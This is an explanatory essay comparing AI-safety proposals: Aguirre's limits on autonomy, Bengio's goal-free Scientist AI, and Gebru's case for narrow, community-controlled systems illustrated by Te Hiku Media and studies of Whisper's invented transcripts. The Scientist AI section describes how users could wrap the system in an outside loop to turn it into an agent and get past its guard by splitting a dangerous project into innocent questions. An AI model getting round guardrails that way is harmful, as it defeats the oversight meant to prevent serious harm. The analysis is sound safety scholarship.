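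Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests that engineers could deliberately weaken the system's ability to plan ahead or train it to avoid questions about what to do. Either would make the oracle less useful. A system that plans poorly would give poor advice on how to end malaria, and one that avoids questions about what to do could explain how the disease spreads but couldn't recommend which villages to treat first.

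So Aguirre expressly permits general and capable oracles, but only if they resist conversion, and he leaves engineers to find out whether such oracles can exist. The most developed attempt to design one comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped invent the methods behind modern AI.

### A scientist with no aims

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system called Scientist AI. It would explain the world and predict what will happen, but would not try to change anything. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

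Like Aguirre, Bengio and his colleagues name three properties that are dangerous together, though they divide them differently. The first is intelligence, which covers both how much a system knows and how well it reasons. The second is affordances, the range of actions open to a system. A person who is completely paralysed may be very intelligent but has no affordances. The third is goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. They argue that removing any one of these properties would prevent most of the ways people could lose control.

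This gives them two routes to a safer machine. One is to restrict intelligence to a narrow field, as with a self-driving car or a robot that runs drug experiments. They think such agents might be safe enough, although several could still collude. The other is Scientist AI, which would keep its intelligence but have no goals and almost no affordances, since it could only report probabilities.

Because Bengio and his colleagues focus on goals, they disagree with Aguirre about ordinary chatbots. Aguirre classes GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy because it mostly answers questions, whereas they judge it by how its makers trained it. A model that has only learned to predict text has no preferences about the world, but further training on people's ratings can give it something like a goal, such as getting approval. A chatbot with such a goal can do harm without access to a bank account or a robot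 arm, because it can influence the people who read what it writes.

### How Scientist AI would work

The design combines a "world model", which produces theories that might explain the available data, with an "inference machine", which uses those theories to answer questions. A user supplies a question and a possible answer, and the machine returns the probability that the answer is true.

It would not pick the best theory and rely on that. Each theory T gets a weight, and the final answer is an average over all of them:

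```
weight(T) is proportional to 2^(−length of T in bits) × P(data | T)

P(Y | X) = the sum, over all theories T, of weight(T) × P(Y | X, T)
```

The first line favours short theories that fit the data. Each extra bit of information needed to state a theory halves its starting weight. The weights are then scaled to add up to one.

Suppose two theories fit everything known about a new drug equally well. Under the simpler theory, the drug is harmless. Under the other, which takes three more bits to state, it has a 90% chance of damaging a patient's liver. The longer theory gets one eighth the weight of the shorter, so its weight is 1/9 and the shorter theory's is 8/9. The probability of liver damage is therefore 1/9 × 0.9, or 10%. A system that trusted only the more probable theory would report no danger. For Bengio and colleagues, the method's main safety advantage is that its answers include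 the uncertainty left by the evidence.

No computer can list every possible theory, so engineers would train neural networks to approximate the calculation. One promising method, the generative flow network, learns to produce theories in proportion to their weights instead of producing only the one with the highest weight. Researchers have made this work for short theories in particular fields, using networks far smaller than the leading AI models. Nobody knows whether it will work for theories about the whole world.

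Scientist AI would also be trained to treat text differently from a language model. A language model trained on the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" learns that people write such sentences. Scientist AI would consider possible explanations for why the sentence was written, such as that the writer had good evidence, was mistaken, or was trying to reassure investors. It would separately estimate the probability that the statement is true. Bengio and his colleagues hope this will produce a system that reports what is likely to be true rather than what a person would be likely to say.

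Once the world model had some good theories, it could generate practice examples for the inference machine. The game of Go shows why this might help. The rules fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. DeepMind's programs became better than any human by playing huge numbers of games generated from the rules, without more human games to copy. Bengio and his colleagues expect science to be similar, because the laws of physics are short and their consequences are extremely hard to work out.

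This full version is a long-term plan. In the meantime, they propose further training an existing leading model to identify ways a request could go badly wrong. They would use this model as a guardrail, a separate system that checks what an AI agent is about to do and blocks actions that look too dangerous.

### Why it has to be general

Bengio and his colleagues want Scientist AI to estimate the probability of any answer to any question, and nothing in its design limits it to one subject. Most of the jobs they propose for it require this breadth. For example, a guardrail for an agent that can write software, send emails and order chemicals has to recognise danger in all three. They say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent might find a way round it. It would also need to understand deception well enough to spot it.

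Bengio and his colleagues also want their machine to help scientists in many fields by suggesting theories and working out which experiment would best decide between them. They hope researchers could also use it to find safer ways of building superintelligence, whereas Aguirre wants people to leave superintelligence alone for now. They are as worried as Aguirre about superintelligent agents, but they offer their machine partly as a precaution in case companies build agents anyway.

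Scientist AI keeps the `predict` step of Karnofsky's program and removes the loop around it. It would only estimate how likely a result is, given an action someone else proposed. This removes much of what worried Bostrom, since the system does not search for high-scoring plans. It does search for theories, but a false theory would get no extra weight for happening to serve some purpose.

Several other features should keep the inference machine from developing goals. It would carry no memory from one question to the next, so it could not pursue an aim over time. Each question would also have only one correct probability, so the machine would have no choice between answers. But predictions can influence events. If a trusted system gave a candidate a 95% chance of winning an election, some of her opponent's supporters might stay home. Bengio and his colleagues therefore propose that the machine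 answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on anything, so that it could not make a forecast come true by publishing it.

A trained network only approximates the correct probability, and its errors might not be random. Bengio and his colleagues argue that more computing power would make the network more accurate and therefore safer, whereas it tends to make agents more dangerous. This is true of the ideal version of their method, but the strict guarantee holds only as computing power grows without limit. Anyone who builds a real system would still need to know how large its errors are and where they occur.

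### Putting the loop back

Scientist AI's designers themselves raise the main technical doubt about it. A user could restore the missing loop with an outside program like Tallinn's, which would also feed the result of each action into the next question. The user would then have an agent with all of Scientist AI's knowledge. Scientist AI's lack of goals or memory wouldn't prevent this, because the user's question would supply a goal and the outside program could keep a record and include it with each question.

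Bengio and his colleagues reply that a second copy of Scientist AI could guard the first. Before releasing an answer, the system would estimate the chance that the question or answer would lead to serious harm, and withhold the answer if that chance was too high. Since the guard would be as capable as the copy it protected, a user should find it hard to fool.

The guard is a reasonable defence against customers who use the system through a company's website. It would be less reliable against someone who divided a dangerous project into many innocent questions, unless it could check them all together. It offers no protection against an owner who has a complete copy of the system and leaves out the guard. Bengio and his colleagues accept this last point, writing that technical measures alone can't deal with such risks and calling for laws and international treaties as well. Karnofsky had been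 just as worried about who would own his tool.

Scientist AI is therefore hard to classify under Aguirre's scheme. It would be extremely general and capable, and by itself it would only answer questions, which suggests tier 2. But if a modest outside program can turn it into an agent, it also meets his definition of strong autonomy and moves up to tier 3. A regulator would have to decide whether to judge it with or without its guard. Aguirre advises assuming that people will remove any safeguard they can from models released to the public. If a company keeps a model private, the answer would depend heavily on how well the company could prevent theft.

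### What is restricted and what is left free

Aguirre's rules and the design of Scientist AI restrict these properties:

- Autonomy, especially in a system that is also general and highly capable. Aguirre would let narrow systems act alone within limits, while Scientist AI would take no actions of its own.
- Goals. Scientist AI must have none. Aguirre has no separate rule about them.
- Total computation, in Aguirre's plan only.
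- The ability to replicate, escape or self-improve without people, which Aguirre would forbid in any system.
- Expertise in a few dangerous subjects, such as virology, which Aguirre would allow under closer supervision.

They leave these free:

- Generality, as long as the system is passive or weak.
- Capability, up to the limit on computation, as long as the system is passive or narrow.
- The choice of task and users. A developer has to name a fixed set of tasks only to claim the exemption for narrow systems.
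- The source of the training data and the treatment of the people who prepare it. Aguirre does want companies to pay for data, but as a separate policy, and a system built on unpaid data could still be tool AI.

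## What do AI ethicists mean by a well-scoped system?

Gebru and Torres begin with choices that Aguirre leaves mostly to developers, such as what a system is for and who uses it. In their paper's abstract, they urge researchers "to work on defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols". Most of the paper is about where the ambition to build AGI came from, and it has nothing like Aguirre's tiers or exemptions.

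The rest of the proposal appears in Gebru's talks and interviews, and in earlier papers she and others wrote about documenting data. Together, they describe a system with a defined task, known inputs and outputs, and known users in a known setting. People have selected and documented its training data and obtained it fairly. Its builders answer to the people it serves.

### A task with right answers

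Gebru's usual example is speech recognition. The input is recorded speech and the output is the words spoken, so engineers know how the output should relate to the input. She told the AI Now Institute that ChatGPT can take any kind of input and produce any kind of output. OpenAI's Whisper, which both transcribes and translates, has added made-up sentences to doctors' notes, and she blames this on the lack of a defined task.

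Regulators need a similar distinction, and *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) bases it on how engineers build a system. Engineers train a task-specific system on examples that pair each input with a correct answer. For instance, they might train a tumour detector to reproduce radiologists' labels on thousands of scans, hoping it will also label new scans correctly. A model built without a particular task in mind counts as general-purpose, even if a company later trains it further for one job.

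Requiring a defined task does not clearly exclude the model behind a chatbot, which is first trained on a very definite task, predicting the next word or piece of a word in a text. The text itself supplies the right answer every time. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out that the same system can look narrow or general depending on how someone describes its purpose. "Next-token prediction" sounds narrow, while "social media" sounds broad. If generality means breadth of use, a simple program for encrypting files is more general than either, because practically everyone's software needs one.

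The paper compares AI systems with large organisations. A company that makes only lifts also has to do accounting, sales and recruitment, but people still call it specialised because it offers few services to outsiders and specifies them clearly. On this view, a system's scope depends on the tasks it does for its users. A chatbot's tasks therefore include writing essays and computer code and giving advice, because users come to it for these, while predicting words is part of its internal operation.

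This explains only some of Gebru's objections. Meta's No Language Left Behind model only translates text between two hundred languages, a task about as well defined as speech recognition. Gebru still uses it as an example of the wrong approach, because she also cares who a system is for.

### Known users in a known setting

Comparing AI with transport, Gebru told the AI Now Institute that no engineer sets out to build a vehicle that might carry one person, a hundred people or some helicopters, by land or by sea. An engineer designing a school bus knows roughly how many children it will carry and what roads it will use, and can choose the brakes accordingly. In medicine, Gebru wants people to choose a specific task for a radiology model and find suitable data for it, and she thinks it makes no sense to claim to be building a "superhuman doctor".

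For language software, the setting includes politics. Lesan, a small company that Gebru works with, concentrates on Ethiopian languages. Its people know how Ethiopia treats its language groups and which political associations each ethnic group carries. Translation software built without that knowledge might, for example, use a name for a group that its members consider an insult. Lesan's knowledge would be of little use in South Africa, but Gebru says investors and customers push such companies to claim they can cover every African language, or the whole world.

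Meta's translator has a clear task but fails her standard because it has no particular users, and its builders could not have known two hundred language communities as well as Lesan knows a few. Failing the standard does not show whether it translates better or worse.

The interview presents Gebru's approach as "frugal AI", meaning AI that needs less data, computing power and money. But frugality alone doesn't make a system well scoped. Gebru had mixed feelings when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a relatively cheap language model. She thought it showed that people innovate when they have to be efficient, but it was still a large language model.

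### Data that people have chosen and described

The requirements about data are older than Gebru's campaign against AGI. In 2018, she and six colleagues circulated a paper called *Datasheets for Datasets*. Electronic components come with datasheets that list their operating conditions, such as temperature and voltage limits, and the paper proposed that datasets should come with datasheets too. These would describe the dataset's purpose, contents, and collection method, and say whether the people in it consented and which uses to avoid.

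*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and others, proposes publishing a model card with each finished model. The card lists the model's intended uses and users, along with uses that are "out of scope". It also reports how well the model works for different groups of people, since a good average can hide bad results for some of them. A sample card for a smile detector lists adding cartoon smiles to photographs as an intended use and judging people's emotions as an unsuitable one.

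*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, criticised the race to build ever larger language models. Google fired Gebru after she refused to withdraw the paper before publication, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023), a report of a talk she gave at Stanford. The paper warned of "documentation debt", which builds up when developers collect text without recording what is in it, until there is too much to describe later. It recommended budgeting for documentation from the start and making datasets only as large as people could document.

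That last recommendation is much more restrictive than the two forms. A datasheet can record that a company copied its data from the internet without asking anyone, and AI companies publish long model cards for general-purpose chatbots. A rule against undocumented data would probably have prevented those chatbots, because much of their breadth comes from enormous amounts of text that nobody has read. Aguirre wants to limit computation rather than data, so a company that stayed below his limit could use as much undocumented text as it liked.

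Gebru and Torres use this older argument in their case against AGI. As Jaiswal summarizes it, people who want a system to do everything need huge datasets, which they are less likely to document or even understand. Pursuing generality therefore makes the data worse as well as the task vaguer.

Documentation also doesn't make data fair. At the Truthdig event, Gebru said companies should have to get permission before using people's data, instead of leaving people to object afterwards, and should have to prove they hadn't stolen it. She thought ordinary regulators could enforce this, since normal corporations also collect data and hire workers.

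Fairness includes the workers who label data and filter out disturbing material. Gebru said in her Stanford talk that the first step was "to appropriately compensate everybody", and predicted that many organisations would decide their tools weren't worth building if they had to make them ethically. Aguirre hopes for a similar effect from strict liability, which would make companies pay for harm after it happens. The compensation Gebru wants would be paid from the start and would be much easier to calculate, but it would do little to stop a company rich enough to afford it.

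### How Te Hiku Media gathers its data

Gebru's fullest example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in Kaitāia, a small town in the far north of New Zealand. In 1867 a law made English the only language for teaching Māori children, and schools later shamed and even beat pupils who spoke Māori. After Māori families began moving to cities in the twentieth century, the share of Māori who spoke the language fell from 90% to 12% within a generation. Te Hiku began broadcasting in 1990 to help revive the language.

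The Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) describes how the station came to build AI. In 2016 its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, began a project to interview native Māori speakers in their nineties. He wanted to put a transcript beside each interview so that learners could look up unfamiliar words, but few people knew the language well enough to transcribe the interviews. Software could do the work only after being trained on recordings that someone had already transcribed.

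Jones and his colleagues avoided this problem by starting with the text. Many learners could read a sentence aloud even if they couldn't have transcribed it from a recording, so the team wrote sentences that covered all the sounds of the language and asked people to record themselves reading them. Every recording then came with its correct transcript.

They turned the work into a competition, with a $5,000 prize for the group that sent in the most recordings, and invited dance troupes and canoe-racing teams to take part. In ten days, about 2,500 people made about 200,000 recordings, or 310 hours of speech. One teacher recorded 4,000 phrases. English models were usually trained on thousands of hours, but 310 hours was enough for Te Hiku to adapt an open-source speech model from the Mozilla Foundation.

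People joined in partly for the prize and partly because Te Hiku told them that it would look after the recordings and they would still own them. In its article *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), Te Hiku explains this promise with the Māori idea of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. A guardian of data has to consider the people in a recording, their ancestry and their relationship with the station. Five tribes of the Far North own Te Hiku collectively, and elders approved its move into digital media at a meeting in 2013.

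Guardianship also restricts Te Hiku's own engineers. A data scientist who wants to try something with the recordings has to ask permission. Jones told the Pulitzer Center that Te Hiku has let some people go because they "just want access to our data".

Te Hiku's staff also choose data for each purpose. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) explain in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that language specialists check every recording and transcript before it can enter a dataset. If a project needs a voice for learners to imitate, the specialists choose native speakers. If it must transcribe all sorts of people, they look for a fair mixture of ages, genders, tribes and levels of fluency. They can also remove offensive material or knowledge that a community doesn't want to share.

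### Who decides that a model is ready

Leoni and colleagues, who work at Te Hiku, also describe in unusual detail how the station decides whether to release a model. By 2024, its transcription model had learned from about 5,000 hours of audio, up from about 400, and its word error rate had dropped from 27% to 10%. Word error rate is the number of words the model gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

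The model still often stopped transcribing when a second person began speaking in an interview, and didn't resume until the first speaker returned. The specialists put together an hour of radio news with many changes of speaker to test for this problem. The engineers then made new training examples by joining recordings of different people. The next version mostly fixed the problem and had a lower word error rate.

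The language specialists also read the new version's transcripts and found a problem that the score didn't reflect. In the far north, native speakers commonly pronounce the Māori "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* ("to listen") sounds like "hakarongo" but is still spelled with "wh". Earlier versions had handled this, but the new one sometimes spelled words as they were pronounced. For example, it transcribed *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which makes no sense.

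A word error rate gives every mistake the same weight. If a new version recovers forty missing words but misspells ten northern ones, its score improves even though it has become worse for the people of one region. In this case the region was Te Hiku's own, and the specialists held back the release until the engineers had fixed the spelling. They had also noticed the model confusing *ko* and *kua*, two words that mark tense, but were willing to release it with that fault because the sentences were still grammatical.

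The team suspected that the trouble came from 930 hours of English they had added to make the model bilingual. The model may have learned too firmly from English words like "happy" to write "h" for that sound. They added about 90 hours of Māori with plenty of regional variety, along with more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switched between the two languages. This improved the error rate again.

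Curated data did not prevent the fault, but the staff knew their data well enough to guess where the fault had come from. This is one case, told by the people who solved it, and other teams might have found the problem by different means. It is still good evidence of what being answerable can involve, because people who spoke for the users could stop a release even when the model had improved on the engineers' main measure.

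### The licence Te Hiku refused

Gebru told the AI Now Institute that an American company once asked to license Te Hiku's data. Te Hiku refused because everything it did had to serve Māori people first. It also objected to Māori people having to buy their language back as a service from the kind of people who had beaten their grandparents for speaking it.

Jones made the same complaint to the Pulitzer Center about the language-learning company Duolingo, which had sought Māori data to build courses it could sell to Māori people. Keoni Mahelona, Te Hiku's chief technology officer, compared this to taking their land and selling it back to them. A generous fee would not have resolved the objection, because the company would still have controlled what it built and what it charged. Fair payment and community control are therefore separate conditions.

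Te Hiku wrote its own licence for sharing data, which gives access only to organisations that respect Māori values, keep to what contributors agreed to, and pass any benefits back to Māori people. By 2022 no other organisation had used the licence, and it was unclear whether anyone could enforce it. Te Hiku also licenses access to its software on terms that forbid surveillance and tracking.

Jones and Mahelona expect they will eventually have to work with large technology companies if they want Māori voice assistants on ordinary phones. Kevin Scannell, a computer scientist who works on Irish, told the Pulitzer Center that a good tool on a website is not the same as one in everybody's hand. The more useful Te Hiku's software becomes, the more people will use it in places Te Hiku doesn't control, which makes it difficult to keep the system within a known setting.

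"The community" is also hard to define. Five tribes own Te Hiku, but people from many other tribes speak Māori. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori commentator who praises Te Hiku's work, argued that it had a conflict of interest when it spoke out about LionBridge, an American translation company that wanted Māori recordings, because Te Hiku was developing Māori language technology itself. Members of those five tribes can hold Te Hiku to account, but a Māori speaker from another tribe may have little more influence over it than over LionBridge.

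### Joining small organisations together

Gebru says much less about how Lesan works. She says that Lesan, like the other small organisations she knows, curates its data carefully and uses small models, but she doesn't say whether Ethiopian speakers can block a release as Te Hiku's specialists can. Lesan matters to her argument mainly because of its commercial problems, which it shares with Ghana NLP, a similar organisation for Ghanaian languages.

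Investors told some of these companies to close, and potential customers told the companies to come back when they covered more languages. Gebru told the AI Now Institute that people at OpenAI and elsewhere also pressured them, warning that OpenAI's models would soon be good enough in their languages to put them out of business. These people argued that the companies would do better to sell OpenAI their data, for what Gebru called "peanuts".

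A charity that works in both Ghana and Ethiopia has good reason to avoid finding, testing and paying a separate supplier for every language. Gebru proposes a federation in which small organisations would share data and offer their services through a single interface. The charity's software would send a sentence in Twi or Amharic to that interface, and the member that specialises in that language would supply the translation. Each member could keep specialising, and together they might compete with a giant company.

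They could also share equipment. Gebru's institute, DAIR, is building its own small computing cluster. It estimates that a one-time investment of $400,000 would buy computing power that costs almost $2 million a year to rent from a cloud company. Because $400,000 is still a lot for a small language company, Gebru wants such organisations to pool their resources.

The federation resembles the composite systems that Aguirre borrowed partly from Drexler, because both would give customers broad coverage by combining specialised parts. But Aguirre wants to divide up the work so that people can follow and control what a powerful system does, while Gebru wants to stop a few companies from owning all of it. Her federation would mostly join systems that do the same job for different communities, so nobody would expect it to amount to AGI.

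She has only sketched the idea, and it has a difficulty. Te Hiku's contributors agreed to let one trusted organisation look after recordings of their voices. If Te Hiku put those recordings into a shared pool, an organisation on another continent could train on them, and the contributors would have to trust its managers too. The members could avoid this by sharing only their finished services, but then a small language would gain nothing from a larger one's data.

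Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language platform, is already trying something similar on a smaller scale. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes it as a seven-year project, funded by a New Zealand government ministry, to let smaller Indigenous communities build their own language tools and keep control of their data. Te Hiku's recording project has collected speech in Hawaiian and Cook Islands Māori, according to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. One researcher used Te Hiku's Māori data and only tens of hours of new recordings to build a first speech model for Cook Islands Māori, which reached about 70% accuracy.

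That worked because the two languages are closely related. Māori also has unusual advantages, since its alphabet and sounds suit tools made for English, and it has enough speakers to produce 310 hours of recordings in ten days. Jason Edward Lewis, who co-organises a network of Indigenous AI researchers, told the Pulitzer Center that most other communities are too small to have such luck. Existing methods may not work at all for the language of the Makah, on the Pacific coast of North America, which has only about a dozen speakers left and can express an entire English sentence in a single word.

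### Generality debt

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make a milder proposal about research goals in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals. The trap closest to Gebru's argument is "generality debt", which means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off important decisions about engineering, science or society.

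The name comes from technical debt, the future work that programmers create for themselves when they take a shortcut. Suppose a city council buys a general-purpose chatbot before deciding what it is for. The council can put off asking which residents need help, what counts as a good answer, and who will deal with complaints. When the chatbot gives wrong advice about housing benefit, the council has to answer all those questions at once, with people already depending on the service.

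The word "generality" makes the postponement easier, because researchers use it for many different things. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight:

- handling a variety of tasks
- being trainable for any task, as opposed to performing many tasks chosen in advance
- coping with tasks or data that were not in the training material
- accepting or producing many kinds of data, such as text, images and tables
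- performing in ways that people find surprising
- pursuing a variety of goals
- accepting problems stated in a general language
- representing information internally in a general form

A system can have one of these without the others. Te Hiku's transcription model has to handle voices it has never heard, but it would be no use for planning a holiday. Aguirre's test for strong generality combines at least two items on the list, since it covers both whether a system does many things nobody trained it for and whether it can readily learn more. When a company announces that its new model is "more general", it may not be clear which of the eight has improved or why that improvement is desirable.

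Their paper makes three recommendations. The first is to describe scientific, engineering and social goals in highly specific terms, so that other people can judge whether the goals are good. The second is pluralism, which means having many worthwhile goals and several ways of reaching each. This could mean spreading computing power more evenly among projects instead of devoting most of it to AGI. The third is to let more people help choose the goals, including users, experts from other fields, the workers who label data, and anyone the results will affect.

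These recommendations are less restrictive than Gebru's position. A group might want to help nurses in rural clinics answer patients' questions in four languages. This goal is specific, and the nurses could help choose it. The group might then decide that a general-purpose model would do the job best. The three recommendations allow this because they apply to the goal, not to the breadth of the system. Gebru would probably tell the group to build a smaller system for a more precisely defined task.

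Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are also less absolute about AGI itself. They admit that they can't rule out the objection that researchers could avoid the traps by defining AGI better. They reject it mainly because people usually adopt AGI as a goal to give the whole field a single aim, which conflicts with having many specific ones. They also think the word attracts too much hype for careful definitions to help. If the field does want a common aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. A laboratory that worked on AGI as one project among many would be ignoring some of their advice without doing what they object to in their title.

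Their third recommendation also gives people less power than Te Hiku does. Te Hiku's language specialists can stop a model that already works well by most measures, whereas nurses who help to choose a goal may have no say once the system exists.

### What an inspector could find in the software

An inspector given nothing but a copy of an AI system could check only some of the conditions for a well-scoped system. She could try out the copy and look at its code, but she couldn't speak to the system's makers or users.

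| Condition | What it concerns | What the inspector would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A defined task | Mostly the software | The system, and a statement of what it is for |
| Known inputs and outputs | The software | The system |
| Known users and setting | Its use | Contracts, licences and evidence of who really uses it |
| Selected and documented data | Its origin | The dataset and its records |
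| Data obtained fairly | Its origin | Proof of consent and payment |
| Builders answerable to the people served | Its origin and use | Knowledge of who can change, delay or withdraw it |

The first two rows describe the software itself and are the closest to Aguirre's definition of a narrow system. The remaining rows describe how people made the system and what they do with it.

The division isn't exact, because how a system is made can change how it behaves. If Te Hiku's training data had contained no northern speakers, an inspector could have discovered this by playing the model a recording of one. She couldn't have learned from such tests whether the speakers in the data had given permission, since a model can learn the same spelling from stolen recordings as from donated ones.

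The conditions about use can also change while the software stays the same. If a police force got hold of Te Hiku's transcription model and used it to listen in on Māori activists, the task, inputs and outputs would be the same as before, and people would still have given the training data willingly. But the model would have new users in a new setting, and the people whose speech it transcribed would have no way to make them stop.

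## Why does each side think its systems can be tested?

Gebru and Torres want every AI system to have a defined task and setting mainly because they think nobody can test a system without them. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Engineers show that a product is safe by testing it under the conditions in which people will use it.
2. A system for every task has no particular conditions of use.
3. Therefore nobody can show that such a system is safe.

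Jaiswal reports that they also call today's would-be general systems "unscoped and thus unsafe". This is a stronger claim than saying the systems can't be tested, since an untested system may still be safe. But if builders have to demonstrate safety first, an untestable product stays off the market whether or not it is dangerous.

Gebru's contrast between speech recognition and ChatGPT shows why a system with one defined task is easier to test. Someone testing a transcription program plays it a recording, compares the output with what the speaker said, and counts the wrong words. Someone testing a chatbot has to choose among endless possible requests, and many of them, such as requests for divorce advice, have no correct answer to compare the output with.

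At least one writer on AGI safety accepts this. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a former engineer recalls that everyone at the old firm knew what each part had to do, such as measure a quantity every few milliseconds with noise below a set limit. The engineer argues that nobody could write such a specification for an AGI as resourceful as Jeff Bezos, since people would want that AGI precisely because they didn't know what it should do next.

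### Highways, cities and "generic" vehicles

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who later joined the AI Now Institute, made the argument in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) using an idea from self-driving cars, the "operational design domain." This is a written description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, so its makers have to state which conditions they tested. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular design of aircraft and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

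General-purpose models have no such description. Khlaaf argues that they have so many possible uses, each with its own risks, that evaluating their safety has become "intractable". She proposes describing the application, the people involved, the parts of the system that could lead to harm, the groups it might treat unfairly, and anything valuable it could damage. Assessors would then list the hazards and rate each by its probability and severity. For example, a hospital's dictation software might often misspell surnames, which would do little harm, and occasionally invent a drug dose, which could be fatal.

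Her conclusion is milder than Gebru and Torres's. She would let people assess a general-purpose model, as long as they did so separately for every intended use. A hospital and a bank that bought the same model would each need their own assessment.

A description of operating conditions is useful only if someone or something keeps the system within them. Pilots are supposed to avoid extreme weather, but a driverless car has to detect conditions it wasn't designed for, such as snow, and stop by itself. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) therefore includes staying within the stated conditions in its definition of safety. The more autonomous a system is, the less its makers can rely on people to keep it within those conditions.

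### Galactica's three days

Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of Gebru and Torres's paper, gives Galactica as an example of a system with no defined purpose and therefore no defined safety test. Meta released this language model for science in November 2022. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Meta advertised that it could summarise papers, solve mathematical problems, write encyclopedia articles and scientific code, annotate molecules, "and more". Users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism, and Meta took down the public demo after three days.

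Meta's researchers had tested Galactica quite extensively. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model scored 68.2% on a test of technical equations, against 49.0% for the latest version of GPT-3, and 77.6% on a standard set of questions about medical research. All these tests had answer keys, but the demo let anyone request an article on anything, and Meta couldn't tell from a score on equations how often such an article would be false.

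Meta could have measured that too, by having experts check a few hundred articles on ordinary scientific subjects. So Galactica is better evidence that Meta left out an important test than that no test was possible. But the "and more" in the advertisement supports Gebru and Torres, because no list of tests could cover everything that phrase might include.

Galactica also shows that curated data doesn't give a system a defined task. It was trained mostly on scientific material, including 48 million papers, textbooks, reference works and databases of proteins and chemical compounds. Taylor and colleagues contrasted this with the uncurated web text used to train other language models. They hoped that knowing what went into a model would let people design models for a purpose, but they gave Galactica many purposes.

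### Sentences nobody spoke

Nobody measured how often Galactica's demo went wrong, but researchers have counted Whisper's errors. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) used recorded interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of speech into 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long, and ran them through Whisper in April and May 2023.

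Invented text tended to change from one run to the next. When one speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl in the April run and one about egg wash in the May run. Koenecke and colleagues searched for segments where the two transcripts differed and Whisper had written more than the speaker said, then checked them by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, since the search would miss any sentence that Whisper invented identically both times.

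Whisper invented text in 1.7% of transcripts for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, and longer stretches without speech made inventions more likely. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a fake web address. Gebru told the AI Now Institute about a remark on a necklace that became a story about a killer with a "terror knife". In the study, the speaker was describing a boy with an umbrella, but Whisper did add the knife and the killing.

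When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 still produced invented text. They found no comparable inventions when they ran the same segments through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. The comparison somewhat favours the competitors, because the researchers had chosen the segments for Whisper's failures, which excluded any recording on which only a competitor's system failed.

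Later researchers have mostly tested with recordings that contain no speech, for which the correct transcript is blank. Two papers tested Whisper large-v3, a widely used version, before and after a repair. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) retrained the model. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) adjusted its internal signals as it ran.

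| Recordings without speech | Invented text before repair | After repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zolkepli: 42 clips of near-silence | 61.9% | 2.4% |
| Zolkepli: real recordings with no voices | 99.9% | 47.8% |
| Aparin and colleagues: non-speech test set | 86.88% | 27.33% |

These rates differ from one another and are much higher than 1.4% because the recordings are much harder for Whisper. A failure rate depends on both the model and the recordings. The repairs help a lot, but some have side effects. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper trained on extra recordings without speech. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it also wrote nothing for 58% of the clips in which someone repeated a word or phrase, a problem that a test using only silent clips would have missed.

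Other speech recognisers share this fault with Whisper. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested three systems from other makers on recordings of noise, and they produced text for 25% to 29% of the recordings.

Gebru blames the text Whisper invents on the ambition to make one model do everything. Zolkepli gives a more specific cause. The part of Whisper that writes the transcript is a language model guided by the sound, and when the sound contains little information, it produces text that is common in its training data, such as "thank you for watching". A program built the same way for English transcription alone could have the same fault. Whisper therefore only weakly supports Gebru's explanation, but it does support her claim about testing. Researchers could find the fault, measure it and check the repairs because everyone agrees that a transcript of silence should contain no words.

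### A number and a reason to believe it

Aguirre wants guarantees for autonomous systems that include a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. In Keep The Future Human, he points out that other industries already publish figures such as the average time between failures and defend them in safety cases.

A safety case starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller claims that somebody can check. Suppose a clinic wants to show that fewer than one in a thousand of its dictated notes will reach a patient's file with an invented sentence. Its safety case might break this into four claims: the software rarely invents sentences in recordings from that clinic, it rejects silent recordings, doctors read each note the same day, and the clinic keeps the audio so that they can check anything odd. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as test results or a log of corrections.

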